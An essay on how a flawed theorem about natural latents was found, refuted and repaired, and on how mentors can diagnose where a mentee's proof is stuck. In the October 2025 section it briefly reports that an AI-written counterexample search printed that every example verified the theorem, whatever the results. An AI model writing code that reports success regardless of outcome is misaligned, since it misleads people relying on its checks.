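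A short proof shows that redundancy is necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ must determine whatever can be computed from each of them alone, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

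A weaker form of redundancy requires only that, once we know one observation, the other tells us nothing more about the latent. Suppose two cameras show whether a lamp is on, and the latent is the state of the lamp plus the result of a coin toss that neither camera can see. The second camera adds nothing to the first, so the weaker condition holds, but nobody can work out the coin toss from either camera. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent stochastic, and call one that meets the stronger condition deterministic.

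In this example we can get a deterministic latent by dropping the coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is always possible, even when the conditions hold only approximately. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and they spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first half of the proof relied on the theorem that Gillen and Harwood later refuted.

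### Resampling a latent

To say how nearly a condition holds, Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution $Q$ predicts outcomes that really come from $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. It isn't symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If a coin is fair and someone expects heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and they think it is fair, the divergence is 0.37.

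Write $X$ for the two observations together and $\Lambda$ for the latent. The two redundancy errors compare the true distribution with versions in which the latent depends on only one observation:

$$\varepsilon_1 = D\big(P(X,\Lambda)\,\|\,P(X)P(\Lambda|X_1)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_2 = D\big(P(X,\Lambda)\,\|\,P(X)P(\Lambda|X_2)\big).$$

Resampling means discarding $\Lambda$ and drawing a new latent at random from $P(\Lambda|X_1)$. The new latent depends only on $X_1$, so its first error is exactly zero. If the old latent contained only information that both observations share, the new one should do nearly as well on the second condition. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was that if both of the old errors are at most $\varepsilon$, and every combination of values has some positive probability, then the new latent's second error is at most $9\varepsilon$. (The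 post resamples from $X_2$, but the claim is symmetric.)

The proof has three steps:

1. Shrink the errors. Replace the latent with one that copies it with probability $1/N$ and is otherwise blank. A blank reveals nothing about $X$, so this divides all the errors by $N$ and leaves their ratios alone. Any counterexample could be shrunk in this way, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
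2. Replace the divergence with a distance. When $Q$ is close to $P$, $D(P\|Q)$ is approximately $2\sum(\sqrt{Q}-\sqrt{P})^2$. This is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, an ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots.
3. Add up the distances. Three steps lead from the new latent's distribution to one that satisfies the second condition exactly. In suitable units, each has length at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the whole path is at most $3\sqrt\varepsilon$, and squaring gives $9\varepsilon$.

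The last step needs the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. KL divergence does not satisfy it, so Wentworth and Lorell needed the second step.

### Small errors, large ratios

The second step needs $Q/P$ to be close to 1 for every outcome, but the first step doesn't bring it any closer. When we make the latent blank most of the time, we multiply the probability of each remaining outcome by the same factor under $P$ and $Q$, so $Q/P$ stays the same.

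Two outcomes are enough to check this. Let the first have probability $z$ under $P$ and $4z$ under $Q$, and let the second have the remaining probability under each.

| $z$ | KL divergence | Approximation | Approximation divided by KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.261 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0166 | 0.0205 | 1.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.00162 | 0.00200 | 1.24 |

As $z$ shrinks, the divergence approaches $(3-\ln 4)z$, or about $1.61z$, and the approximation approaches $2z$. Both go to zero, but the approximation stays about 24% too high.

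An error of 24% would only have made the 9 somewhat larger. The approximation is much worse when $Q$ is far below $P$. If the first outcome has probability $z$ under $P$ and a millionth of that under $Q$, the divergence is about $12.8z$ but the approximation is just under $2z$. We can make the divergence exceed the approximation by any factor by lowering the outcome's probability under $Q$ further.

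Gillen and Harwood explained the flaw by pointing to the third-order term, the first that the approximation drops. One of the authors replied under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that this wasn't obviously fatal, because every term is multiplied by $P$ and so still goes to zero. The third-order term does go to zero, but the second-order term, which the approximation keeps, does so just as fast. In the table's example, the third-order term remains about a third the size of the second-order term.

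The flaw is only in the second step. The third step is sound for errors of any size, so the argument proves a bound on Hellinger distance, but not on KL divergence.

### Two alarms

The theorem is also false, as a small example shows. A house has a hall alarm, $X_1$, and a kitchen alarm, $X_2$. On a given day, both ring with probability $z$, only the hall alarm rings with probability $z$, and otherwise neither rings. The latent is a copy of $X_2$.

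The kitchen alarm determines this latent, so $\varepsilon_2 = 0$. If the hall alarm rings, the latent is equally likely to be on or off, so $\varepsilon_1 = 2z\ln 2$, or about $1.39z$.

Now resample from the hall alarm. When it rings, the new latent is on with probability one half, and when it doesn't, the new latent is off. Suppose we know only that the kitchen alarm is silent. The hall alarm is probably silent too, so the chance that the new latent is on is only about $z/2$. If we then learn that the hall alarm is ringing, the chance rises to one half. The size of that jump depends on how rare $z$ is, and for small $z$ the new latent's second error is about

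$$\frac{z}{2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{z} + 0.31\right).$$

Dividing this by the old error gives a ratio that grows as $z$ shrinks. It is 2.6 when $z$ is one in a thousand, 5.1 at one in a million and 10.1 at one in a trillion. It passes 9 at about one in 50 billion, and it has no upper limit. (The theorem requires every combination to have positive probability, but we can give the missing ones a far smaller probability without noticeably changing these figures.)

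### A counterexample mistaken for a bug

In their later account, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood say they started a Dovetail project to get some experience with the proofs and planned to try for the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the pair began, so they decided to work through it and improve the bound instead. They weren't looking for an error, though Gillen had already commented on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the first step "feels like magic" and made him a little suspicious, but that the rest made sense to him.

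Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they tested it numerically and found violations. One of them was convinced that these were rounding errors and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. They had already gone through the proof and felt confident of every step, so they had reason to trust it over the numbers. They then used sympy, a program that can calculate to any number of digits, and found a case where the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones. Because of this result, they rechecked the proof and found the flaw.

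Wentworth and Lorell had found similar violations in their own search, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and they too had assumed numerical error. The highest ratio they reported in their post was about 4, measured against the sum of the old errors. With the alarms, the ratio rises very slowly and passes 9 only when probabilities are tiny, so a search might miss the bad cases. Rounding error was also a reasonable guess for probabilities that small. Even sympy sometimes dropped digits without warning, and Gillen and Harwood eventually switched to Mathematica.

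Blaming rounding error, like monster-barring, immediately removes the counterexample and leaves the claim unchanged. But anyone can test this excuse by calculating more precisely, which isn't possible with a new definition. One of Wentworth and Lorell set aside the day to check the finding, and they soon agreed that the problem was real and strengthened the counterexample. They could have restricted the theorem to distributions without very rare events, but they didn't. Gillen and Harwood later found an example in which the ratio goes to infinity.

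This is good evidence about how to diagnose a failed proof. The counterexample showed that some step was wrong, even though two careful readers had accepted every step. The flaw then explained why the counterexample had looked like a bug. The case is weaker evidence about mentoring, because Gillen and Harwood were researchers checking other people's work, not the authors' mentees. They spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding the flaw and several more days verifying it. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week can't check proofs this closely.

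### Measures and conjectures that didn't survive

Wentworth and Lorell had said they expected the result about deterministic latents to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. After the refutation, they wrote under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was "fundamental and fatal" for a large part of their theory. The theorems in *Natural Latents* still hold, because they assume the stronger form of redundancy and so don't need resampling.

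They posted eight numbered updates as they worked. One idea was to measure errors only in predictions about the observations and ignore the latent. They liked the principle that errors should ultimately be about what agents can observe. But a commenter asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial, and they agreed that this form of the measure didn't work for those conditions.

Another idea, which they called chainability, was that if a distribution nearly satisfies two conditions, imposing one and then the other shouldn't move it far. Lorell soon falsified the most general version numerically. After some back and forth with a language model, they proved it for the two redundancy conditions. Let $Q$ be the distribution in which the latent depends only on $X_1$, let $S$ be the one in which it depends only on $X_2$, and let $R$ be the result of imposing the first condition and then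 the second. They showed that

$$D(P\,\|\,R) \le D(P\,\|\,Q) + D(P\,\|\,S).$$

The proof is short. The left side equals $D(P\|S) + D(S\|R)$, and $D(S\|R)$ is at most $D(P\|Q)$ because averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them.

This resembles the refuted theorem but bounds a different quantity, $D(P\|R)$. The new latent has distribution $Q$, so its second error is $D(Q\|R)$. In the alarm example, $D(P\|R)$ is about $1.19z$, below the bound of $1.39z$, while $D(Q\|R)$ has no such limit. The two differ because of days when the hall alarm rings, the kitchen alarm is silent and the latent is on. $Q$ gives these days probability $z/2$, but $R$ gives them almost none and so predicts them very badly. They don't affect $D(P\|R)$ because they never happen under $P$.

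### The repair of October 2025

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a theorem that does hold, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$JS(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is how much we learn, on average, about which one a sample came from when a fair coin toss decides which to sample. It is symmetric and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the proof can add up distances without shrinking the errors or approximating anything.

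Now let $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_{med}$ be the old latent's two redundancy errors and its mediation error, all measured by the new divergence. The path from $Q$ to $R$ goes through $P$ and $S$:

1. From $Q$ to $P$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$, by definition.
2. From $P$ to $S$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$, also by definition.
3. From $S$ to $R$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$, because $S$ and $R$ are averages of $P$ and $Q$, and averaging can't increase this divergence either.

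So the new latent's second redundancy error is at most $(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2$. If both old errors equal $\varepsilon$, this is $9\varepsilon$ again. A similar path bounds the new mediation error by $(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{med}})^2$, which the refuted theorem hadn't covered. Lorell combines these into a simpler but looser bound, under which none of the new errors exceeds

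$$5(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_{med}).$$

With the alarms, the old error is about $0.43z$ and the new one about $0.39z$, so the ratio of new to old stays near 0.9 however rare the alarms are.

Lorell's numerical tests found no violations. A commenter also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a search for counterexamples, and found none. This adds very little evidence, because the commenter hadn't read the code. The first script ended by printing that all examples verified the theorem, whatever the results, and the first version of the second search soon produced undefined values. The proof is short enough that reading it is a better check.

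Changing the measure of error until the theorem comes out true could be monster-barring. But Lorell made the change openly, and the new measure is a proof-generated concept because it has the property that the proof needs. To pass the tests of a good repair, it also needs uses outside this proof, and Lorell writes "We aren't sure" about whether to adopt it more widely.

Commenters disagreed about this. One gave a good reason to keep KL divergence. It measures how much worse predictions or compression get when using the wrong model, so we'd expect minds to settle on models that keep it low. If natural latents are supposed to explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts, this loss seems to be the relevant one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the trouble with the alarms by limiting how much any one bad prediction can count, but an agent that relies on those predictions still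 suffers the full loss.

Wentworth and Lorell give another example, in which two agents' predictions have a modest KL divergence but their natural latents are very different. One agent is almost certain that a million-bit message gets through a channel intact, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but the natural latent is the whole message for the first agent and nothing for the second.

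### Back to the original conjecture

The October theorem repaired the resampling step but not the result it had supported, since the rest of that proof used KL divergence. Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture part time. They looked first at deterministic latents that anyone can construct for any pair of observations. A constant latent meets both redundancy conditions perfectly, and its only error is the mutual information $I(X_1;X_2)$, the amount that each observation reveals about the other. A latent that copies $X_1$ has only one error too, the uncertainty about $X_1$ that remains once we know $X_2$, written $H(X_1|X_2)$. A copy of $X_2$ works the same way. So there is always a deterministic latent with a total error of at most

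$$\min\{I(X_1;X_2),\ H(X_1|X_2),\ H(X_2|X_1)\}.$$

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. Gillen and Harwood tried and failed to prove this bound, and a commenter on *Small Steps* then showed that it is false. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be strings of $2k$ random bits that agree on the first $k$ and are independent on the rest. The shared bits form a natural latent with zero error, but each of the three quantities in the minimum is $k$ bits. This counterexample rules out the proof strategy but does not refute the conjecture, because the latent is already deterministic.

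Numerical searches suggested the conjecture was true. Harwood reported that, in the distributions they had tried, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best stochastic one. Gillen and Harwood later estimated the worst ratio at about 1.82 when each observation had two possible values, and found nothing reliably higher with three. Searches had misled both pairs before, but this time they also had most of a proof for the special case where each observation's two values are equally likely.

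On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, and an edit at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to it. He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean. The proof shows that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most $C$ times that of any stochastic latent. It uses the original errors, which are based on KL divergence.

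The new proof restores the main result of August 2025, but the resampling theorem is still false. The constant is also much worse than the 9 that Wentworth and Lorell thought they had in 2025. It started at $C = 1771$, and other contributors have since lowered it to 698 and then to 96. One of them has also reported that the true value is at least 1.948. If so, the earlier searches came close to the worst case but missed it.

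There is unusually good evidence that Lorell proved the statement he intended. Another researcher had independently formalised the same conjecture without AI before the announcement, and then used Lorell's files to prove that version too.

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. Another theorist wanted a version in which the deterministic latent also had to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. It uses two bits that usually agree, and a latent that copies the first bit one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant one. A deterministic latent can match that only by depending on the bits all the time, which makes its redundancy error at least 100 times as large.

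Nobody has yet explained in ordinary prose why the theorem is true. Lorell left the argument out of his announcement because it was too ugly to read, and when someone asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he had no idea. Wyeth's worry about verdicts without intuitions applies here, even though a complete proof exists. Lorell wants a simpler proof, preferably one that shows how to construct the deterministic latent. One theorist had spent weeks trying to get a similar proof out of Claude Fable, and intends to spend as long as necessary understanding the argument once somebody finds a version with a small constant.

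## How a mentor reads the point where a mentee is stuck

Few mentors can give a mentee's proof as many hours as Gillen and Harwood gave the resampling theorem. A mentor with less time can ask the mentee questions whose answers depend on what has gone wrong, instead of checking every line.

### The hour, in order

The day before the meeting, the mentee sends about a page containing the claim, the attempt, the exact line where the attempt stops, and the smallest case they have tried. The claim should have its quantifiers and assumptions written out, as in the camera example. The attempt should be the one that failed, because tidying it up first may remove what the mentor needs to see. The mentee should locate the problem as exactly as "I can't get from line 2 to line 3" does, rather than writing "I'm stuck on uniqueness." The smallest case is the easiest item to leave out, and if it is missing,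 the mentor can spend the first ten minutes working through one with the mentee.

When they meet, the mentor first asks the mentee to state the claim without looking at the page. If the mentee wrote "every agent" but now says "any reasonable agent", they have probably noticed a case that worries them and haven't written it down, so the mentor asks which agents are unreasonable.

Then the mentor asks what the stuck line amounts to in the smallest case, and whether it is true there. The answer narrows down the cause:

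- If the mentee can't say, the trouble is with the definitions, and the proof can wait.
- If the line is false, they have a counterexample to the step, and they check whether it also breaks the claim.
- If the line is true for a reason that appears nowhere in the assumptions, that reason is probably the hidden assumption.
- If the line is true for a reason that would work in general, the mentee may only lack a technique for writing it down.

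In the toy proof about two buttons and two doors, the second line is that the machine can open either door on request. This is true when each button opens a different door. If the mentor asks why, the mentee will say that each door has a button. That isn't among the proof's assumptions, so the mentor has found the gap without looking for a counterexample.

In the last case, the mentor can name one relevant fact and wait. None of these questions will show that the mentee is stuck on a famous open problem restated in new vocabulary, so the mentor has to recognise the problem or ask somebody who would.

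A mentee who can't answer at all usually needs an easier question. *What Math Means to Me* (Guth, 2026) describes how teacher and student "try to find the confusion" together, because if one part wasn't clear, something simpler probably wasn't clear either. When the student explains an idea back, the teacher may realise that the original explanation was confusing, so a mentor should consider that their own earlier suggestion may have caused the mentee's current problem.

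Guth also points out that it can be hard to find an easier problem by cutting down the original, just as biologists can't study half a cell as a warm-up. His example is the restriction problem, which is about the patterns that many overlapping waves make. Mathematicians stuck on it turned to the Kakeya problem, which is about overlapping tubes in space. That problem sounds as if it belongs to another field, but it isolates an essential part of the difficulty. If the difficulty vanishes whenever the mentee cuts the problem down, the mentor can look for a different problem that keeps it.

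At the end of the hour, the mentee writes down what they will try next and what result would make them give up the claim. They can begin next week's page with what happened.

### Patterns to look for

A mentor can often spot one of these patterns while reading the page, before asking anything.

| What the mentee does | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a definition between lines | One word is covering two concepts | Give each meaning its own name and rewrite the proof |
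| Can't give an example of the object | They are working from a picture, or nothing satisfies the definition | Build one together, with two states and two actions |
| Says "the agent wants" where the model has only a utility function | They are using beliefs, plans or self-awareness that the model lacks | Replace "wants" with the formula and see whether the line still follows |
| Needs a new assumption at every step | The claim is false in general, or the assumptions are slowly becoming the conclusion | Look for one system that satisfies them all, and ask what the conclusion adds |
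| Can prove only the trivial case | The proof depends on something special about that case | Try the next smallest case and find the first line that changes |

"The agent wants" is often harmless shorthand, but it causes trouble when the mentee draws a conclusion from "wants" that doesn't follow from the formula. For example, a mentee might write that an agent wants high utility, so it wants to keep its utility function, so it will resist anyone who tries to change it. If the agent in the model can only press button A or button B, nothing in the model corresponds to resisting. The mentee may be right about real agents, but they need a model in which somebody can try to change the utility function and the agent can act to stop them.

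A proof that works only in a trivial case is easy to misread as progress. Suppose a mentee proves that an agent with only one available action always acts optimally. This is true whatever the agent's goal is, because the agent has no alternative, and the proof will fail as soon as there are two actions. A proof that works for two actions but fails for three is much more useful, because the mentee can compare the cases and see what the third action changed.

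These patterns are only clues. Good mathematicians also change definitions partway through rough work, though they usually notice. The suggestions in the third column take little effort to try, so a mentor can make them even when unsure of the diagnosis.

### An invented conversation about goals

The following conversation is invented. A mentee has proposed that "a goal is whatever the system's behaviour optimizes", and wants to prove that each system has exactly one goal. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and a system's behaviour optimizes that function if the system never passes up a higher score that was available. The mentee's page has this attempt:

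1. Suppose the behaviour optimizes two utility functions, $u$ and $v$.
2. Then $u$ and $v$ rank the outcomes in the same order.
3. So $v$ is just $u$ on a different scale.
4. So they are the same goal.

The mentee says they are stuck at line 3 and asks whether there is a standard theorem about rescaling. They have left the smallest case blank.

The mentor asks for the simplest system that the claim covers, and the mentee suggests a thermostat. It can leave a cold room at 15 degrees or heat it to 20, and it can leave a hot room at 25 or cool it to 20. In both cases, it brings the room to 20.

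"What is its goal, by your definition?" the mentor asks.

The mentee gives 20 degrees a score of 1 and the other two temperatures 0. "It never passes up a higher score, so that works."

"Can you find different scores that pass the same test?"

The mentee tries 0 for 15 degrees, 2 for 20 and 1 for 25, then swaps the 0 and the 1. Both assignments pass. "But one ranks too hot above too cold, and the other ranks them the other way round," the mentee says. "So the mistake is in line 2, because they don't have to agree on the order."

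The mentor asks what minimum condition a set of scores must meet to pass. "20 can never score below the others," the mentee says. "So they could all be zero. But then anything passes, even a broken thermostat." The mentee suggests ruling out constant functions.

"Would that have helped with the two you just wrote down?"

"No," says the mentee. "Neither of them is constant."

The mentor could see that line 2 was false before the meeting, but never mentions it. The mentee had asked for a technique, and a mentor who answered the question as asked would have spent the hour on rescaling. (Line 3 does have a fault, but the mentee can repair it by counting two functions as the same goal whenever they rank the outcomes the same way.)

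If each temperature can score 0, 1 or 2, there are 27 utility functions, and the thermostat's behaviour optimizes 14 of them. Ruling out the three constant functions leaves 11. That repair is close to monster-barring, because it removes the most embarrassing counterexamples without fixing their cause. The mentee could instead require the system's choice to be strictly better than the alternative. Only five functions pass this stricter test, but they still differ on whether 15 degrees is better than 25.

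The thermostat never has to choose between those two temperatures. If it faced every pair of outcomes, and its choice was strictly better each time, at most one ranking would fit its choices. There might be none, because the choices could form a cycle, such as 20 over 15, 15 over 25 and 25 over 20. So the mentee could prove something about systems that face every pair, and would then have to ask whether any real system does.

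If the mentor had said "constant functions" at the start, the mentee might well have excluded them and come back a week later with the other 11. But leading someone with questions is slow, and it gets tiresome when the mentee just lacks a fact. If every set of scores they tried had given the same order, the mentor should have told them about rescaling and moved on.

### What mentors report

John Wentworth mentored a single apprentice, a business school academic with a doctorate in operations research. In the discussion under *The Apprentice Experiment*, he describes a "delicate balance" between having the mentee learn to recognise failures and change direction without relying on the mentor, and making sure they don't stay stuck for too long. He often finds Socratic questioning useful for this. He adds that once somebody has pointed out a mistake, it is usually worth explaining the general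 pattern and how the mistake fits it. After the thermostat conversation, for example, the mentor could say that a definition based on behaviour leaves open whatever the behaviour never tests. The two-button claim failed for much the same reason.

Wentworth also thinks that mentors have skills they can't explain and may not notice, and that a mentee picks these up by watching the mentor work and then trying the same thing. This is a reason for the mentor to sometimes get stuck in front of the mentee, on a problem neither of them has prepared.

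Wentworth's later verdict on the experiment was mixed. The practice loop he had planned never properly got going. He had given the apprentice a lot of freedom over what to work on, and thinks he should have assigned problems, especially early on. They had also covered technical material before practising with typical examples, and he realised only "pretty late" that the apprentice lacked this skill and that it was extremely important. He now thinks technical study is much more worthwhile for someone who has it. This supports asking for an example early in the first meeting, though it is one mentor's judgement of one apprentice, and he had decided at the outset not to measure any particular outcome.

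Dovetail's founder similarly regrets how much freedom he gave his fellows. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he describes letting them choose the projects that interested them most, which left four people on four projects. They collaborated less, and he was less useful to them because he found it harder to follow their work. He thinks some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project. The weekly meetings were mostly check-ins too brief for everyone to follow each other's work, and he wishes he had asked for presentations a few weeks in. Wentworth came to favour teams of about three people working on the same problems in the same room, since they stay more focused for the same amount of his attention. A teammate who knows the definitions can also ask for the smallest case when the mentor isn't there.

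George Robinson, who trained as a number theorist and whose theory stream is described in MATS's *George Robinson*, prefers fellows who can do productive research without formal problem statements, and discusses a few possible projects with each of them. In *An interview with Bernard Teissier* (2026), the mathematician argues against playing safe when supervising doctoral students. He says truly original research involves a lot of risk, but it is very tempting to give a student a problem the supervisor already knows how to solve. He talks to his students more than most supervisors do, and advises other supervisors to take on only people they enjoy talking to.

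Wentworth and Teissier disagree less than they seem to, because a mentor can assign exercises in the first weeks and leave the risks for later. Exercises also make it easier to tell why a mentee is stuck. If the mentor knows a claim is true, a failed proof must be due to the mentee's technique or understanding, whereas a research claim might itself be false. A mentor could assign one true statement and one false one in the first week, without saying which is which, and watch how the mentee handles each.

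A mentor needs more than mathematical skill to understand where a mentee is stuck. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is by an organiser who had promised the first 300 applicants personal feedback and planned to have more technical teammates give it. Useful feedback required good communication, a sense of what alignment research requires, and several free hours a day. Only the organiser had all three, so nobody else could take over. This and other delays made the programme start two weeks late, and about 15 of the 298 people who had signed up took part. The feedback was on applications rather than proofs, but a mentor who wants to hand over the weekly meeting to a strong mathematician may have the same problem.

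### When to step in

Mentors disagree about how long to leave somebody stuck, and they mostly argue from a few people they have taught. Education researchers have tested a related question in classrooms, whether students should try a problem before or after being taught the method. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies in a 2021 meta-analysis, which ETH Zurich publicised in *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021). On tests of understanding and of applying an idea to new problems, students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first would beat about 64% of those who had the lesson first. On tests of carrying out a procedure, the order made no real difference (−0.03).

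Sinha and Kapur also estimate an effect of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. That is odd, because disappointing results are the most likely to go unpublished, so a correction should normally lower an estimate. Their method uses only statistically significant results, and 0.36 seems the safer figure. Kapur also developed productive failure, the best-known version of trying first, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. In about half the comparisons, researchers didn't randomly assign students to try first or be taught first, so the groups could also have differed in other ways, such as who taught them.

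The advantage of trying a problem before the lesson was larger when the lesson built on the students' own attempts. It disappeared for children in the second to fifth grades, and for general skills such as designing a fair test, where having the lesson first did slightly better. One explanation for the result on general skills is that students working alone get little feedback about which of their steps failed. A mentee with a stalled proof is in much the same position, so a mentor has reason to respond to the attempt in detail.

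The advantage may also shrink as the material gets more complicated, and agent foundations is complicated. As a sign of this effect, Sinha and Kapur cite *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, which reports two randomised experiments on Year 5 students (about ten years old) learning about light energy.

ETH Zurich's article reports a result from students on a university course, who are closer in age to alignment fellows. The students could attempt extra exercises before five key lectures each semester, and roughly 60% did. Historically, about 55% of students had passed the course, and the success rate among those who did the exercises was 20 percent higher. But the exercises were voluntary, so keener students may have chosen them and passed for other reasons.

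The students in all these studies eventually got a lesson, so the studies support letting somebody try before explaining, but not withholding the explanation. The result for procedures also suggests that a mentor loses little by just naming a missing technique, though applying a finding from school mathematics to research is a stretch.

Larsen and Zandieh's *Proofs and refutations in the undergraduate mathematics classroom* (2008) recasts Lakatos's methods as a framework for teaching. They describe an episode in an abstract algebra class where students, with guidance, reinvented some of the mathematics in ways that strongly resembled his account. This is good evidence that real students can work like the fictional pupils in his dialogue, but a single episode can't show that they learn more that way than from an ordinary lesson.

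Komatsu and Jones (2017) say that few studies have examined how to deliberately bring proofs and refutations into classrooms. They designed tasks for geometry software and followed three upper secondary students through one of them. Pimm, Beisiegel and Meglis question using Lakatos's dialogue as a model classroom, in reply to an article that had treated it as almost ideal for teaching. Their doubt seems reasonable, because Lakatos wrote the pupils' lines and had them find each counterexample when he needed it.

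Doctoral supervision in mathematics looks like a better comparison, but there is more advice about it than evidence. Braun (2024) writes in *Advice for New Graduate Advisors* that mathematics departments often train advisers informally and ad hoc, so many new advisers work in some isolation, guided only by their own experience. Guidance from the London Mathematical Society describes supervision meetings of one to two hours and warns that the supervisor may be the only person with whom a student can discuss the work. Teissier approves of requiring a second adviser for every student. The mathematician Lauren Williams told Harvard GSAS in an interview that her job is to help students find the right direction and coach them as best she can.

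Misfeldt and Johansen (2015) studied how working mathematicians choose problems. The mathematicians found the choice difficult, and the paper lists the negative emotions of being stuck as a topic for future research. Guth describes these emotions from experience. When an idea of his fails, he starts to doubt whether he is "good enough", and he says most graduate students go through a period when the work stops feeling meaningful. A mentee in that state may take a question about the smallest case as an accusation, so it helps if the mentor has already asked the same question when the proof was going well.

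The settings also differ in what the mentor knows. A classroom teacher knows the answer and the right concept, and can explain both within hours or days. A mathematics supervisor may not know the answer, but the definitions are usually settled, and the student has had time to learn them. According to a statement from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, students take two to three years of courses before they begin research. In alignment theory, the mentor may know neither the answer nor the right definition, and the fellowship lasts about three months.

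There seems to be no controlled study of alignment mentoring. The closest evidence comes from programmes' surveys of their own participants. Mentors at MATS estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18% on average, and 75% of the scholars in a 2024 extension of MATS published results in some form, including blog posts and code. Neither figure is evidence about how a mentor should respond when a proof stalls.

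So a mentor has to borrow findings from other settings, and the most transferable is probably that help should come after an attempt and build on it. The page the mentee sends is a reasonable test of whether they have made an attempt. Once they can fill in all four items, another week alone is unlikely to teach them much, and they should be free to ask for help before the next meeting. If they can't, the mentor can ask for the missing item instead of an answer to the whole problem.

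### Proofs to write by hand

A mentee can now get help at any hour by pasting the line where they are stuck into an AI system. If the system finishes the proof, the mentee has an answer, but the mentor can no longer tell from the page where the mentee got stuck, only where the model stopped. Mentees should therefore say which lines they wrote themselves.

Etingof bases his guide for young mathematicians on the principle that they should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. They should understand every detail they use, write it up in their own way, and be able to explain it on the spot. He thinks using AI for exercises set by a mentor is a bad idea, and compares it to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. He is much more permissive about research, but recommends that beginners ask for hints before full solutions. He considers struggling with a problem the only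 way to develop the intuition for a breakthrough, and says this struggle matters more for people with less experience.

In *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, Wyeth worries that reading proofs gives less practice than writing them, but he is enthusiastic about reading in general. He writes that being able to ask for a good textbook on any topic would be "a game changer", and that a textbook on computational complexity substantially enriched his concepts for thinking about intelligence, although he had invented none of the results and done little research in the area. So he seems to think that people can pick up concepts by reading, but need to write proofs to become fluent with them.

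Neither of them cites a study, and the advice may not last. Etingof expects his guide to go out of date "in no time". Practising proofs may also become less useful if machines soon write them all, but alignment theorists need more than theorems. They also need to judge whether a definition of "goal" is any good, and the mentee with the thermostat learned something about that when the second line of their own proof failed. A model could have supplied the constant function in seconds. The mentee would then have known that the claim was false, but might not have noticed that they had been assuming an order between 15 and 25 degrees.

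This suggests a rough division of labour between mentee and model. Mentees should work by hand through the smallest cases and the first proof that uses any new definition, because that is how they learn what the definition means. They should also attempt the stuck line themselves before asking a model about it. They can reasonably hand over long calculations, literature searches and large hunts for counterexamples, especially once they have written down what they expect to find, so that if they are wrong they have a belief of their own to correct. Guth thinks that really wanting an idea to be true, and then having to admit that it is wrong, teaches people to be honest with themselves.

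Having a model generate examples can help a mentee, but it can also hide a missing skill. In Etingof's guide, Andrew Sutherland writes that working out how to generate examples for an abstract question, then writing and running the code, might once have been a whole research project, and that current models can do it. He adds that explaining what you want to the model helps you understand the problem. His view seems right for a search over thousands of cases. But Wentworth's apprentice lacked the skill of producing typical examples, and asking a model for them would have hidden this from both of them for even longer.

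A mentee can also start from a machine-written proof and try to rewrite it so that people can follow it. In a comment that Etingof includes, Paul Seidel argues that solving a problem has always meant that the mathematical community understands it, and that whoever publishes an AI's proof still has that work to do. Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents badly needs such a rewrite, but it is probably too hard for a first project. The mentee could instead read a shorter proof, close the file, write the argument out from memory, and bring the mentor the first line they can't justify.
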